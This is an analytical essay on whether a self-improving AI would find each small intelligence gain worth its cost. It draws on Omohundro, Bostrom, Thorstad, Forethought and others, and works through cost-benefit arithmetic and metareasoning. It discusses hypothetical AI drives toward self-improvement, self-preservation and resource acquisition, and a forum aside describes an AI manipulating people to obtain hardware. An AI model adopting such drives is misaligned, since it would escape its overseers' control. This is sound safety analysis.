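# Whether the next small gain in intelligence is worth its cost to a self-improving AI

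## The proposal and the claim it answers

A self-improving AI is an artificial agent that can change its own software or hardware, or build a better replacement. Such an agent can choose how to spend its time and resources. It can work on its goals with the abilities it already has, gather resources or influence, or first make itself more intelligent, meaning better at finding actions that achieve its goals. Many writers on the risks of advanced AI expect almost any capable agent to choose more intelligence, and to keep choosing it. If each improvement makes the next one faster or larger, the result could be an intelligence explosion, a sequence of self-improvements that ends far above human level.

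A sceptical proposal is that the agent might not make that choice. Self-improvement takes time, computation and effort, so a rational agent would weigh each small gain in intelligence against the resources it requires and what else they could be used for. It might therefore stop improving itself early or never begin.

Both sides rely on a distinction between two kinds of goal. An agent pursues a terminal goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps to achieve a terminal goal. For a robot whose terminal goal is to deliver coffee, staying in working order is an instrumental goal, since a broken robot can't deliver coffee. If the robot could deliver the coffee only by wrecking itself, it would no longer have that reason to stay intact. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, states that in a well-functioning mind, instrumental goals last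 only while they are useful. More intelligence is an instrumental goal for most of the agents at issue, so the same condition applies to it.

### Why an AI would improve itself

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the claim its best-known form. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. A drive to self-improvement is near the top of his list.

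Omohundro (2008) argues that a goal-seeking system looks ahead to the consequences of its actions and chooses those it believes most likely to meet its goals. One action open to it is to alter its own software or physical structure. Many alterations would do damage, but some would help it reach its goals more effectively over its entire future. Because these changes "last forever", they can bring huge benefits, so the system will be strongly motivated to find and make them. The argument does not depend on what the goal is, so it would apply to a chess program as much as to a system that looks for cures.

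In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk from March 2008, Omohundro (2009) warned that a change which subtly altered a system's goals could make it behave very badly, by its present standards, for the rest of its existence. This danger is called goal drift, a difference between the terminal goals of an agent and those of its successor, the system that exists after the change. Omohundro expected systems to deliberate carefully before modifying themselves. He also said that a system would have an incentive to remove all irrationalities from its own reasoning if that were "not too expensive in terms of resources". This condition makes cost relevant, but Omohundro did not explain how a system would weigh the cost against the benefit.

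In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the claim into one case of a general thesis, which he called instrumental convergence. According to this thesis, some instrumental values would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal across a wide range of final goals (his term for terminal goals) and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The five he discussed are self-preservation, preserving one's present goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. The case for cognitive enhancement is that better reasoning tends to produce better decisions, which make success more likely. Bostrom thought the word "drive" unhelpful because it suggests a psychological pull. Most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

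Bostrom gives more of his discussion of cognitive enhancement to the qualifications than to the case in its favour. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for intelligence of its own. If intelligence takes time and effort to acquire, or needs more storage and processing, an agent might prefer to have less of it. His example from nature is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. An agent may also have goals that involve ignorance of certain facts, or strategic reasons to stay ignorant.

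An agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept a series of bets that together guarantee a loss. Omohundro expected a self-improving system to seek out and repair such weaknesses, even before an adversary found them. Bostrom replied that an agent that expects no clever bookmakers, or never bets, loses little by leaving its beliefs incoherent and saves the effort of correcting them.

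Bostrom argued that an agent would place a very high instrumental value on cognitive enhancement in a "special case", where it has fairly unbounded goals and is in a position to become the first superintelligence and so shape the future as it prefers. In other cases, the value depends on the agent's goals and situation. He reasoned similarly about technology, saying that even a superintelligence without rivals might leave a technology undeveloped if the cost was too large for the expected benefit.

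Later restatements can be broader. *Instrumental Convergence*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, presents self-improvement as something a superintelligence will undertake whatever its goals, to find better solutions to all its other problems. It also predicts that such a system will prefer faster plans, other things being equal, because a shorter plan leaves fewer chances for something to go wrong. These two predictions can conflict, since an agent that stops to improve itself starts its other work later.

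### The reply of 2011

*Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* had appeared by mid-November 2011 on LessWrong, a discussion forum about rationality and AI. The post focused on the resources that self-improvement requires. Its author suspected that each increase in intelligence makes the next one take more computation, so recalcitrance, a system's resistance to further improvement, grows along the way. If the computation and time needed to discover an improvement vastly outweighed any increase in intelligence, the author reasoned, more intelligence might not be an instrumental goal even for a perfectly rational agent. The agent could instead use its existing intelligence to pursue its terminal goals directly, or invest in "other means of self-improvement, e.g. more efficient sensors".

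The argument is conditional, and the post contains little evidence that the condition holds. Its author admitted this: "We simply don't know if intelligence is instrumental or quickly hits diminishing returns." The condition is also very strong, because it requires costs to *vastly* outweigh *any* increase in intelligence.

A more modest version considers one step at a time, where a step is a single self-modification that takes time and resources and yields a small gain in intelligence. This version is an interpretation of the post, since neither the author nor any commenter stated it. It needs only the weaker premise that, when the agent has to choose, the next step's gain is worth less than the time and resources it takes, by any margin. It also supports a weaker conclusion, because an agent could take many worthwhile steps before reaching one that isn't worth taking.

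The comment closest to the proposal is about a paperclip maximiser, the stock example of an agent whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The commenter wrote that such an agent would make itself only as intelligent as it estimated to be best for making paperclips. The commenter thus implied a stopping point but gave no method for finding it.

The remark came during a long dispute in which another commenter had argued that general intelligence is instrumental by definition, since it is the ability to acquire, organise and apply information. The sceptic answered that usefulness does not make more intelligence easy to acquire or worth the effort, and pointed out that only a few tens of species have developed intelligence, which suggests that it takes a lot of resources. The sceptic conceded that this evidence was weak. The other commenter replied that natural selection favours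 whatever spreads genes, so the rarity of intelligence in nature shows little about a designer who is aiming at it, and that anyone who has found a better design can copy it almost without limit. Copying means that the work of discovery is done only once, but every copy of the more intelligent system still uses resources for as long as it runs.

According to another comment in the thread, the return depends on the scale of what the agent controls. An algorithm that needs a one-kilowatt computer cluster and improves efficiency by 5% would be a waste for a robotic vacuum cleaner, which uses a few watts, but worthwhile for a power station. On those figures, the algorithm saves as much power as it uses when the machinery it controls draws 20 kilowatts.

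One commenter warned that an AI would not necessarily be safe just because its self-improvement stopped early. An AI with a good model of the world could be extremely destructive without improving itself at all, for instance by running on many fast processors at once.

### The comparison in numbers

In a constructed example, an agent produces one unit a day of whatever its goal requires. Its horizon, the time left in which results count towards its goal, is 100 days. A step would stop production for five days and then raise daily output by 10%. If the agent skips the step, it produces 100 units. If it takes the step, it works for 95 days at 1.1 units a day and produces 104.5, so the step is worth taking.

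In general, let *R* be the number of days left, *c* the number of days the step takes and *g* the gain as a fraction of present output. The agent produces *R* units without the step and (*R* − *c*)(1 + *g*) units with it. The step pays when

(*R* − *c*)(1 + *g*) > *R*, which rearranges to *R* > *c*(1 + *g*)/*g*.

With *c* = 5 and *g* = 0.1 the threshold is 55 days.

| Days left | Output from direct work | Output with the step | Difference |
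|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 16.5 | −3.5 |
| 50 | 50 | 49.5 | −0.5 |
| 55 | 55 | 55 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 104.5 | +4.5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,094.5 | +94.5 |

This calculation follows the one-step rule, under which the agent takes a step only if that step is worth its cost without counting any later steps. It also assumes that the agent knows *c* and *g* in advance, which a real agent may not.

The table supports Omohundro's argument for long horizons. He reasoned about benefits that last forever, which amounts to an infinite horizon. An agent that takes the step catches up on day 55 with one that doesn't and stays ahead from then on, so with enough time any lasting gain makes up for a finite loss. The argument weakens as the horizon shortens, for example when the goal has a deadline.

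A gain's small size doesn't count against it either. The threshold is *c*/*g* + *c*, so it depends mostly on the ratio of the time an improvement takes, *c*, to the gain it brings, *g*. A 1% improvement that takes half a day has a threshold of 50.5 days, slightly lower than the 55 days for a 10% improvement that takes five. A 1% improvement that takes five days needs a horizon of more than 505 days. To argue that small steps are not worth taking, a sceptic has to show that they take too much time for the gain they bring.

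Direct work is only one alternative to taking a step. The step's opportunity cost is what the agent would have gained from the best other use of the same time and resources. Suppose, following the 2011 post, that the agent could spend the same five days on better sensors and raise its output by 15%. It would then produce 109.25 units in 100 days, against 104.5 with the step. If it has time for only one of the two, it should choose the sensors, even though the step would also produce more than direct work alone.

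If the agent can do both and the gains multiply, it should do both: 90 days at 1.265 units a day gives 113.85 units. The sensors then only delay the intelligence step. They make it not worth taking at all only if they do part of the same work, so that more intelligence adds little once the agent has better data. With 95 days left after buying the sensors, the agent should take a five-day step only if it raises daily output by more than about 5.6%. The same test applies to money, hardware or power, which may reduce the value of added intelligence or increase it.

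### Being useful and being pursued

The example also shows where the proposal departs from instrumental convergence. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026), a philosopher critical of arguments for existential risk from AI, observed that Bostrom's definition joins two claims with the word "implying". The first, which Thorstad called Goal Realization, is that several values would increase an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. The second, Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue such values. He argued that many writers establish Goal Realization and then assume that Goal Pursuit follows.

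Thorstad, writing about the claim that AI systems will seek power over humans, argues that agents may not pursue something that would help them achieve their goals, because they have several goals and will not sacrifice all the others to one. Money, for example, would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others.

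Having more intelligence can also help an agent when acquiring it would not, because making the improvement takes too much time. This can happen even to an agent with a single goal and no scruples. If someone gave the 10% improvement to the agent with 50 days left, it would produce 55 units instead of 50, so greater intelligence is useful to it, as Goal Realization holds. If it has to spend time making the improvement itself, it produces only 49.5 units, so it does better to leave its intelligence as it is.

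Some statements of the thesis obscure this difference. *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft paper by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, describes Bostrom as holding that certain means are "worth pursuing" for a wide range of ends. A means can be useful for all of those ends but not worth pursuing for most of them, because whether it is worth pursuing also depends on what an agent must give up to get it. Bostrom allows for this in his remarks on time, effort and expert advice. The proposal therefore conflicts less with his paper than with versions of the thesis that omit those remarks.

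Thorstad also argued that evidence that agents will seek something does not show how far they will go to get it. Most people pursue some money, for example, but very few pursue world domination. A prediction of an intelligence explosion faces the same difficulty, because it requires an agent to take a long series of steps, each of which must be worth taking when its turn comes. The agent with 100 days left has good reason to take the next step, but the arithmetic does not show that it would have reason to take the twentieth.

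## What a step costs and what it returns

The calculations so far used assumed values for the days a step takes (*c*) and the fraction by which it raises output (*g*). In each step, the agent uses time and resources to make a discovery, such as a faster algorithm. The discovery makes the agent more intelligent, and the extra intelligence lets it produce more of whatever its goal requires. The search for the discovery accounts for most of *c*, while *g* depends on how much intelligence the discovery adds and how much that intelligence raises output.

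A weak link anywhere in this chain lowers the return on the whole step. Economists measure a link's strength by its elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when one input rises by 1%. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) multiply the elasticities of the links to get the strength of the whole chain. Suppose 1% more computing speed makes an agent 0.5% more intelligent, and 1% more intelligence raises its output by 0.5%. A discovery that speeds up its computations by 4% then adds about 1% to output. If the agent's work depended less on intelligence, so that 1% more intelligence raised output by only 0.1%, the same discovery would add about 0.2%.

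### What a discovery costs

An agent has to search for possible improvements, run experiments to see which work, pay for the computing they use, and test the best one before relying on it. Its ordinary work may stop while it does this. The resources spent on a successful improvement also include those spent on the failed attempts before it.

Spending at AI companies gives a rough idea of how these costs divide, although people still direct much of the research there. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training a model, and another that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. On these figures, an agent that counted the cost of building its successor but not the cost of finding out what to build would greatly underestimate *c*.

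Time can be harder to save than computing power. Training the most powerful systems can occupy large data centres for several months, according to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If each generation can design a successor only somewhat better than itself, and every successor needs a long training run, each step takes months, however quickly the agent thinks of the improvement.

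Forethought suggests several ways to reduce these costs. Developers can run small experiments and extrapolate from them, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing. A capable AI could find mistakes in an experiment before running it and stop the run as soon as the result was clear. It could also use part of any gain in training efficiency to shorten training. If training became 30 times more efficient, the AI could train the new system in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective computing.

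An agent can take a step without stopping all other work. If the agent in the basic example uses a fifth of its capacity on the step for 25 days, instead of stopping production for five, it loses the same five units of output but gets the gain 20 days later. Its total falls from 104.5 units to 102.5. Working in the background makes more sense when the step is mostly waiting for results, because the agent's capacity would otherwise be idle.

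### How much intelligence a discovery adds

An agent that finds a faster algorithm can measure the speedup exactly by timing the algorithm. Measuring how much more intelligent the algorithm has made the agent is harder, because intelligence has no agreed unit.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, illustrates how far growth in hardware can outpace growth in intelligence. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in those 50 years, which he expects many readers to find implausible. He also cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, researchers used exponentially more computing power over time, but performance improved only linearly.

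That contrast depends partly on the choice of scale. In the Elo ratings used for chess and Go, a fixed difference in points corresponds to a fixed ratio between the players' expected scores. Each equal gain in rating therefore multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by the same factor, so progress that looks linear in rating points looks exponential in odds. Neither scale is the correct measure of intelligence.

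Cunningham and colleagues face the same difficulty. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, and they acknowledge its flaws. They take the exponential of the index to use it in their equations. That choice affects some of their elasticities but not the strength of the whole chain, because a change of unit that raises one elasticity lowers the next. For the same reason, an agent could compare the resources it puts in with the output it gets, without measuring its intelligence.

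Measuring an agent's output is a poor way to detect small gains. If its daily output varies with a standard deviation of 10%, its average over 100 days still has a standard error of 1%. A step that added 1% would be hard to tell from luck, and 100 days may be all the agent has. It can test itself on standard tasks instead, but testing takes time and the tasks may not resemble its real work.

A large improvement to one component may also add little to the whole. Thorstad borrows a point from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's work can go faster but the remaining tenth can't, the algorithm can never run more than ten times as fast. Returns shrink long before the agent reaches that limit. Doubling the speed of the improvable part makes the whole algorithm 82% faster. A second doubling adds 69%, a third 53%, a fourth 36% and a fifth 22%. If each doubling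 takes the same resources, the return on those resources keeps falling, even though the discoveries are equally impressive.

Cunningham and colleagues expect this pattern to produce "growth spurts" in AI, periods of fast progress that end when the components that AI can't yet improve begin to hold back the rest. Some components also have limited room to improve. A program that uses its processor at 50% efficiency can at most double its speed by using the processor better.

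### Whether each step costs more than the last

The 2011 post assumed that every increase in intelligence makes the next one harder to achieve. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives a simple formula for this, in which the rate at which intelligence grows equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the effort put into the improvement, weighted by the quality of that effort.

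Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, worked out what the formula implies. As a system becomes more intelligent, it can put more effort into improving itself. If optimisation power rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two increases cancel, and intelligence grows by roughly the same amount each month without an explosion.

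When each step adds the same amount of intelligence, later steps are less worthwhile. Suppose an agent's output is proportional to its intelligence and each five-day step adds one unit. At ten units, a step adds 10% and is worthwhile only if more than 55 days remain before the deadline. At 100 units, it adds only 1%, and the threshold rises to 505 days. An agent with a fixed deadline would eventually stop improving itself, but if the deadline were distant, it could first become many times more intelligent.

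Thorstad argues that recalcitrance does rise in practice. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, where the easy ones are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending, but by the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, agricultural research spending in developed countries rose by over 60% while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. In computing, he cites Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity about every two years. Research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept up the pace only by spending far more on research.

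People did all of this research, and an AI researcher would have advantages such as a larger memory. Thorstad accepts that this may help, since part of the decline comes from researchers having to know more and more. But he thinks easy discoveries run out because of the problems themselves, so a better researcher would run out of them too. This seems right, though it doesn't show how soon the decline would outweigh the researcher's growing ability. His figures come from fields where researchers did not become more able with every discovery.

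The semiconductor figures also count against the proposal that a rational agent would stop early. Chip companies kept paying for improvements for more than 40 years, even as the research needed for each one became up to 18 times more expensive. Their customers evidently valued faster chips enough to cover the cost.

#### The argument from computational complexity

A commenter on *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* gave a mathematical reason to expect each gain in intelligence to take more work than the last. Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class P contains the problems that an efficient algorithm can solve, and NP contains those whose solutions an efficient algorithm can check. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would give an efficient algorithm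 for every problem in NP. Almost all experts believe that P and NP differ, in which case no efficient algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem.

Finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities is NP-hard. Ten cities allow 181,440 different trips, and 20 cities allow about 60 million billion. Some methods are faster than trying every trip, but in the worst cases the work still grows very steeply with the number of cities. The commenter pointed out that circuit design involves versions of this problem, and that memory management involves another NP-hard problem, graph colouring. An AI designing better hardware and software for itself might therefore run into diminishing returns quickly.

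The commenter also listed ways the argument could fail. The classification ignores constant factors, so a method that becomes impractical on very large problems may still run quickly at the sizes engineers need. The average case of an NP-hard problem may be easy even if the worst case is hard, and the cases that come up in practice may have regularities an algorithm can use. Another participant objected that a system could improve itself by solving a vast number of easier problems. The commenter answered that the problems involved in self-improvement seem to be hard ones, but saw the argument as a reason for more research, not a refutation of rapid self-improvement.

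An agent can also avoid the difficulty of finding the best possible circuit, because it only needs one that improves on its present circuit by enough to justify the search. The proposal concerns modest improvements, and hardness results about finding the optimum are weak evidence of how much computation it takes to find those.

Algorithms have improved at very different rates. Forethought cites an analysis of many classes of algorithm over several decades, applied to large problems. Nearly half of the classes hardly improved. In about a quarter, efficiency doubled every one to three years on average, and in another quarter it doubled in less than a year. An agent's recalcitrance, or how hard it is to improve, would therefore depend heavily on which algorithms it relied on and how much work people had already done on them.

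#### Benthall's argument from prediction

Benthall also offered a theoretical argument about prediction, a skill that almost any goal requires. He modelled a predicting system with Bayes' rule:

P(*H* | *D*) = P(*D* | *H*) × P(*H*) / P(*D*)

In Bayes' rule, P(*H* | *D*) is the probability of a hypothesis *H* after the system has seen data *D*. The system calculates it from the prior, P(*H*), which is the probability it gave the hypothesis beforehand; P(*D* | *H*), the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true; and P(*D*), the overall probability of the data. Benthall identified four things such a system could improve.

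| Factor | Best possible value | Recalcitrance |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the calculation | Perfect application of the rule | Infinite at the limit |
| Speed of the calculation | Maximum speed of the hardware | Infinite at the limit |
| Prior | The true prior | Infinite, since the system has no intelligent way to change it |
| Data | No limit | Unknown; depends on the environment |

He concluded that changes to a system's own algorithms soon reach a limit, and that to improve further it would mainly need faster hardware and better data. It can't get either by thinking alone. More data doesn't always help, because a biased sample can make predictions worse even when the calculation is correct.

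The argument implies a limit to self-improvement through software, but the next step requires a lot of resources only when the system is near that limit. Forethought estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months, which suggests that existing systems were not near the limit. The claim about priors also follows largely from a definition. An AI can try several starting assumptions and keep the ones that predict best. By Benthall's definition, this is learning from data rather than improving its prior, but the AI would still predict better.

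### When progress slows but a step still pays

Suppose that each step in the basic example still adds 10% to output, but the steps take 5, 10 and 20 days, and so on, doubling each time. These times already allow for the agent's greater ability after each step. An agent with 100 days left produces 104.5 units if it takes one step. It should then stop, because a second step raises total output only if more than 110 days remain. The agent has 95, so a second step would lower its total to 102.85 units.

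| Steps taken | Total output, 100 days | Total output, 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 104.5 | 1,094.5 |
| 2 | 102.85 | 1,191.9 |
| 3 | 86.5 | 1,284.4 |
| 4 | 36.6 | 1,354.3 |
| 5 | not enough time | 1,360.9 |
| 6 | not enough time | 1,213.5 |

An agent with 1,000 days left should take five steps, even though its progress slows throughout and the fifth step takes 16 times as long as the first. Because each step takes longer than the last, an agent with ten times as many days should take only four more steps.

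Research on returns to self-improvement mostly concerns whether progress speeds up rather than whether the next step is worth taking. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) uses the term "return on cognitive reinvestment" for how much further an AI improves by putting its gains back into improving itself. He illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, where *k* was the average number of new neutrons that resulted from each neutron. The reaction levelled off when *k* was below one and doubled every two minutes when *k* was 1.0006.

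The corresponding argument for *k* below one in AI is that most interesting tasks need exponentially more computing for each linear gain. Work *w* then returns only log(*w*), and reinvesting the return adds almost nothing. With natural logarithms, for example, 1,000 units of work return 6.91, and reinvesting that raises the return only to 6.915. The opposing argument is that human evolution did not need exponentially more selection to produce large gains in ability, and that people have never been able to reinvest their inventions in bigger or faster brains, as an AI could. Yudkowsky admits that his summary of the evolutionary evidence is greatly simplified. The evidence also concerns natural selection, whose experiments did not have to fit within a limited budget.

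Even if *k* is well below one, the original 6.91 units may have been worth the work. An agent can use *k* to estimate how much further gain will follow from a step, but not to judge whether the step's own gain justifies the effort. Yudkowsky adds that a rational agent will invest where it expects the highest returns and look for ways around any obstacle. This weakens arguments that consider only one route to greater intelligence, since the agent can switch to an easier one.

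#### Estimates for AI research

Forethought summarises the balance between rising difficulty and growing ability in one number, *r*, which is how many times AI software doubles in capability or efficiency each time the total research done on it doubles. Forethought assumes that AI does all of the research and that the hardware stays the same. Each doubling of the software then takes about 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before, so doublings speed up if *r* is above one and slow down if it is below one.

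In a toy model, one AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers double its efficiency, so that two copies can run on the same hardware. If the next doubling needs six papers and the one after that needs 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, each takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so the second takes 1.5 months. If this continued without limit, efficiency would become infinite after eight months, so the model must break down before then.

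Estimates of *r* are based on past human research. The research group Epoch estimated 1.4 for computer vision, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic problem. Forethought's best guess for AI software was about 1 to 4, after adjusting upward for kinds of progress that these studies leave out. Forethought then lowered the range to about 0.5 to 2 because past researchers had ever more computing power and might have discovered less with fixed hardware. The final range includes both acceleration and slowdown.

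A single step can be worthwhile anywhere in that range. A doubling has a gain of 100%, so under the one-step rule it is worth taking whenever the agent has more than twice as much time left as the doubling takes. At *r* = 0.7, if the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Even the 100-day doubling is worthwhile for an agent with more than 200 days left, provided its output rises in proportion to its software. Forethought calculates that software would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year in this case. An agent could become far more capable through steps that are each worth taking, without anything its makers would recognise as an intelligence explosion.

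Cunningham and colleagues studied AI research as it was in September 2026, with people and AI systems working together. They looked for the conditions for a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power for training. In a note from METR (2026), an organisation that assesses the risks of frontier AI, two of them said they wanted to know whether to expect capabilities to accelerate.

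Their condition is met when the product of three numbers exceeds one. The first is the return to research, which corresponds to Forethought's *r*. They set it at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year. Their measure of effort includes computing power for experiments, whereas the Epoch studies counted only researchers. The second is the response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency, which they put at about 6.5. Given those two estimates, the third number, the increase in research effort from one extra point of capability on the Epoch index, has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

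Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence for this last number, so they estimated it roughly. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that its Claude models made them about four times as productive. The index had risen by 16 points since early 2025, when estimates of any benefit were inconclusive. A fourfold increase in productivity over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. On this estimate, AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration, and they thought the fourfold figure was probably too high. But they also thought the return per point was rising, so they did not rule out an acceleration in the near future.

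A step can be worth taking even if it falls below the 15% threshold. If the output that matters is research, a step that raises research productivity by 9% is worth taking whenever the time left is more than about 12 times the length of the step. For a five-day step, that is about 61 days. A company or an AI could therefore have good reasons to keep making such improvements even if the process as a whole did not accelerate.

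### What limits the use of extra intelligence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested in 2024 thinking about the marginal returns to intelligence, or how much more an agent achieves with a little more intelligence when everything else stays the same. The returns are low when something else limits the agent, such as a lack of data, slow experiments, physical processes that take a fixed time, or people who have to agree first.

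An agent might work in ten-hour cycles, thinking for two hours and then waiting eight for a chemical reaction. If it doubles its thinking speed, a cycle takes nine hours and output rises by 11%. A second doubling shortens the cycle to 8.5 hours and adds only 6%. Even instant thought would raise output only 25% above the original level. Suppose each doubling takes five days, during which the agent produces nothing. The first doubling is then worthwhile if more than 50 days remain, the second if more than 90 and the third if more than 170. The agent will eventually stop upgrading, even though each doubling still takes only five days.

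Speed is only one form of intelligence, however. A more intelligent agent might also choose its reactions better. If it needed half as many, its output would double even though each reaction still took eight hours. Forethought expects automated researchers to save experiments in this way, by setting better priorities and learning more from each result. How many they could save depends on how much they can work out from what they already know, since they would still have to run a reaction when nothing else could reveal the answer.

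*Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* argues that the environment would severely constrain a self-improving AI. To become good at social manipulation, the AI would have to deal with people and wait for their reactions. To get better hardware, it would have to go through existing factories and persuade people to help, and they might become suspicious. Commenters answered that an AI could hold text conversations with many people at once, and that a convincing business plan could bring it large resources on credit. Both replies describe ways to do more in parallel, which gives the AI more data each day but doesn't shorten a process that has to happen in sequence.

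The link between AI capability and business output can be weak. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years, even though AI capabilities rose greatly in that period. Slow adoption may explain much of the result, so it doesn't show that more intelligence would be of little use to an agent free to apply it. But many agents would have to work through organisations like these.

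Cunningham and colleagues also separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Algorithms are comparatively easy to test, so AI may become much better at improving them without a similar gain elsewhere. Narrow progress could also improve broad capabilities, for instance if the AI discovered a way to learn new tasks from far fewer examples. Without that broader gain, an AI whose goal was to deliver coffee could find each improvement to its algorithms faster than the last and still deliver no more coffee. It would then have no reason to take the next step.

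## How an agent can estimate a step before taking it

An agent needs to know a step's cost and gain before making the discovery that the step depends on. The earlier examples supplied these figures, but a real agent would have to estimate them, which takes time it could spend on its goal. Chess programs have a simpler version of this problem, because they have to choose how long to search before each move.

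### The value of a computation

The usual approach is to choose computations by how much they would improve the final decision on average. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, trace this approach to 1968, when Matheson and the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed it. Good later described an ideal he called type II rationality, quoted by Russell and Subramanian in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes to the agent, weighted by their probabilities.

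Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, applied the idea to the board game Othello, and Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning*, summarises their general theory. Its central quantity is the value of a computation:

value = expected utility of the action chosen afterwards − expected utility of the action now preferred − cost of the delay

Suppose an agent has 100 days left and makes one unit a day by a familiar method. A new method is equally likely to yield 1.2 units a day or 0.7. That averages 0.95, so the agent prefers the familiar method and expects to make 100 units. If it stopped work for two days to calculate the new method's true yield, it could then use the better method, for an average of 1.1 units a day. Over the remaining 98 days, it would expect to make 107.8 units, so the value of the computation is 107.8 − 100 = 7.8 units. With fewer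 than 22 days left, the value would be negative.

All the benefit comes from the chance that the agent will change its mind. If the new method could never yield more than 0.95 units a day, the agent would keep the familiar one whatever it learned, and the two days would be wasted.

Thinking often improves an answer gradually instead of settling the question all at once. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, consider a doctor who needs a diagnosis while delay harms the patient. In one of their models, an answer is worth 1 − e^(−*kt*) after *t* seconds of thought, where *k* measures how fast it improves, and each second of delay costs *c*. The agent should stop when another moment of thought would add only as much as it costs, which happens at

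*t* = ln(*k*/*c*)/*k*.

With *k* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.04, the agent should think for 9.16 seconds, and the answer is worth 0.23 after subtracting the loss from delay. If the loss per second doubles, the agent should stop after 2.23 seconds, and the net value falls to 0.02. If the loss is 0.1 or more per second, the agent should act at once, because the answer never improves by more than 0.1 per second. The same prediction about self-improvement follows from the sceptical proposal.

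To apply the general formula, an agent has to know what it will do after the computation. Russell and Wefald simplified the problem by assuming that the agent then acts immediately, which let them value each computation as if it were the last. The one-step rule for self-modification relies on the same assumption. Russell and Wefald showed that the assumption does not always hold and can make an agent stop too soon. Even so, their Othello program soundly beat a standard search program while examining significantly fewer positions.

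### When the computation changes the agent

A chess program that spends longer on one move improves only that move, but one that finds a faster way to choose moves can use it for every later move.

Horvitz and Breese calculate the value of an added capability as the agent's remaining lifetime times the rate at which problems arise times the average gain per problem. The capability in their paper was planning how to solve a problem before starting, but the formula also applies to faster reasoning. Suppose a self-modification raises *k* from 0.1 to 0.11 in the model above. The agent gains about 0.035 on each problem where delay subtracts 0.04 per second, and about 0.020 where it subtracts 0.08. If it meets both kinds equally often, the average gain is 0.027. If making the modification used up one whole unit of value, the most that any single answer can be worth, it would not be worthwhile for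 one problem, but the agent would recover the loss after 37.

The formula requires a forecast of the problems the agent will meet, and it assumes that solving one does not affect the others. A mistaken estimate can also do more lasting harm than it would in a chess program, which may play one bad move if it misjudges the value of further thought. An agent that adopts a harmful modification may keep making bad decisions until it notices and reverses the change.

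An agent can also use the value of a computation to decide whether to investigate a step. The step in the basic example takes five days and raises output by 10%. Suppose an agent with 100 days left thinks the step has an even chance of working and will otherwise gain it nothing. Taking the step would then yield an expected 95 × 1.05 = 99.75 units, slightly less than the 100 it would make by direct work. The agent should take the step only if it puts the chance of success above about 53%.

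A one-day test that showed whether the step would work would change the decision. If the result was good, the agent would take the step and produce 1.1 units a day for 94 days, making 103.4 units. If it was bad, the agent would work at the old rate for the remaining 99 days and make 99 units. The average is 101.2 units, compared with 100 if the agent neither tests nor takes the step, so the test is worth 1.2 units even though the step was not worth taking without it. If the test took three days, the average would fall to 99.1 units, and the agent should neither test nor take the step.

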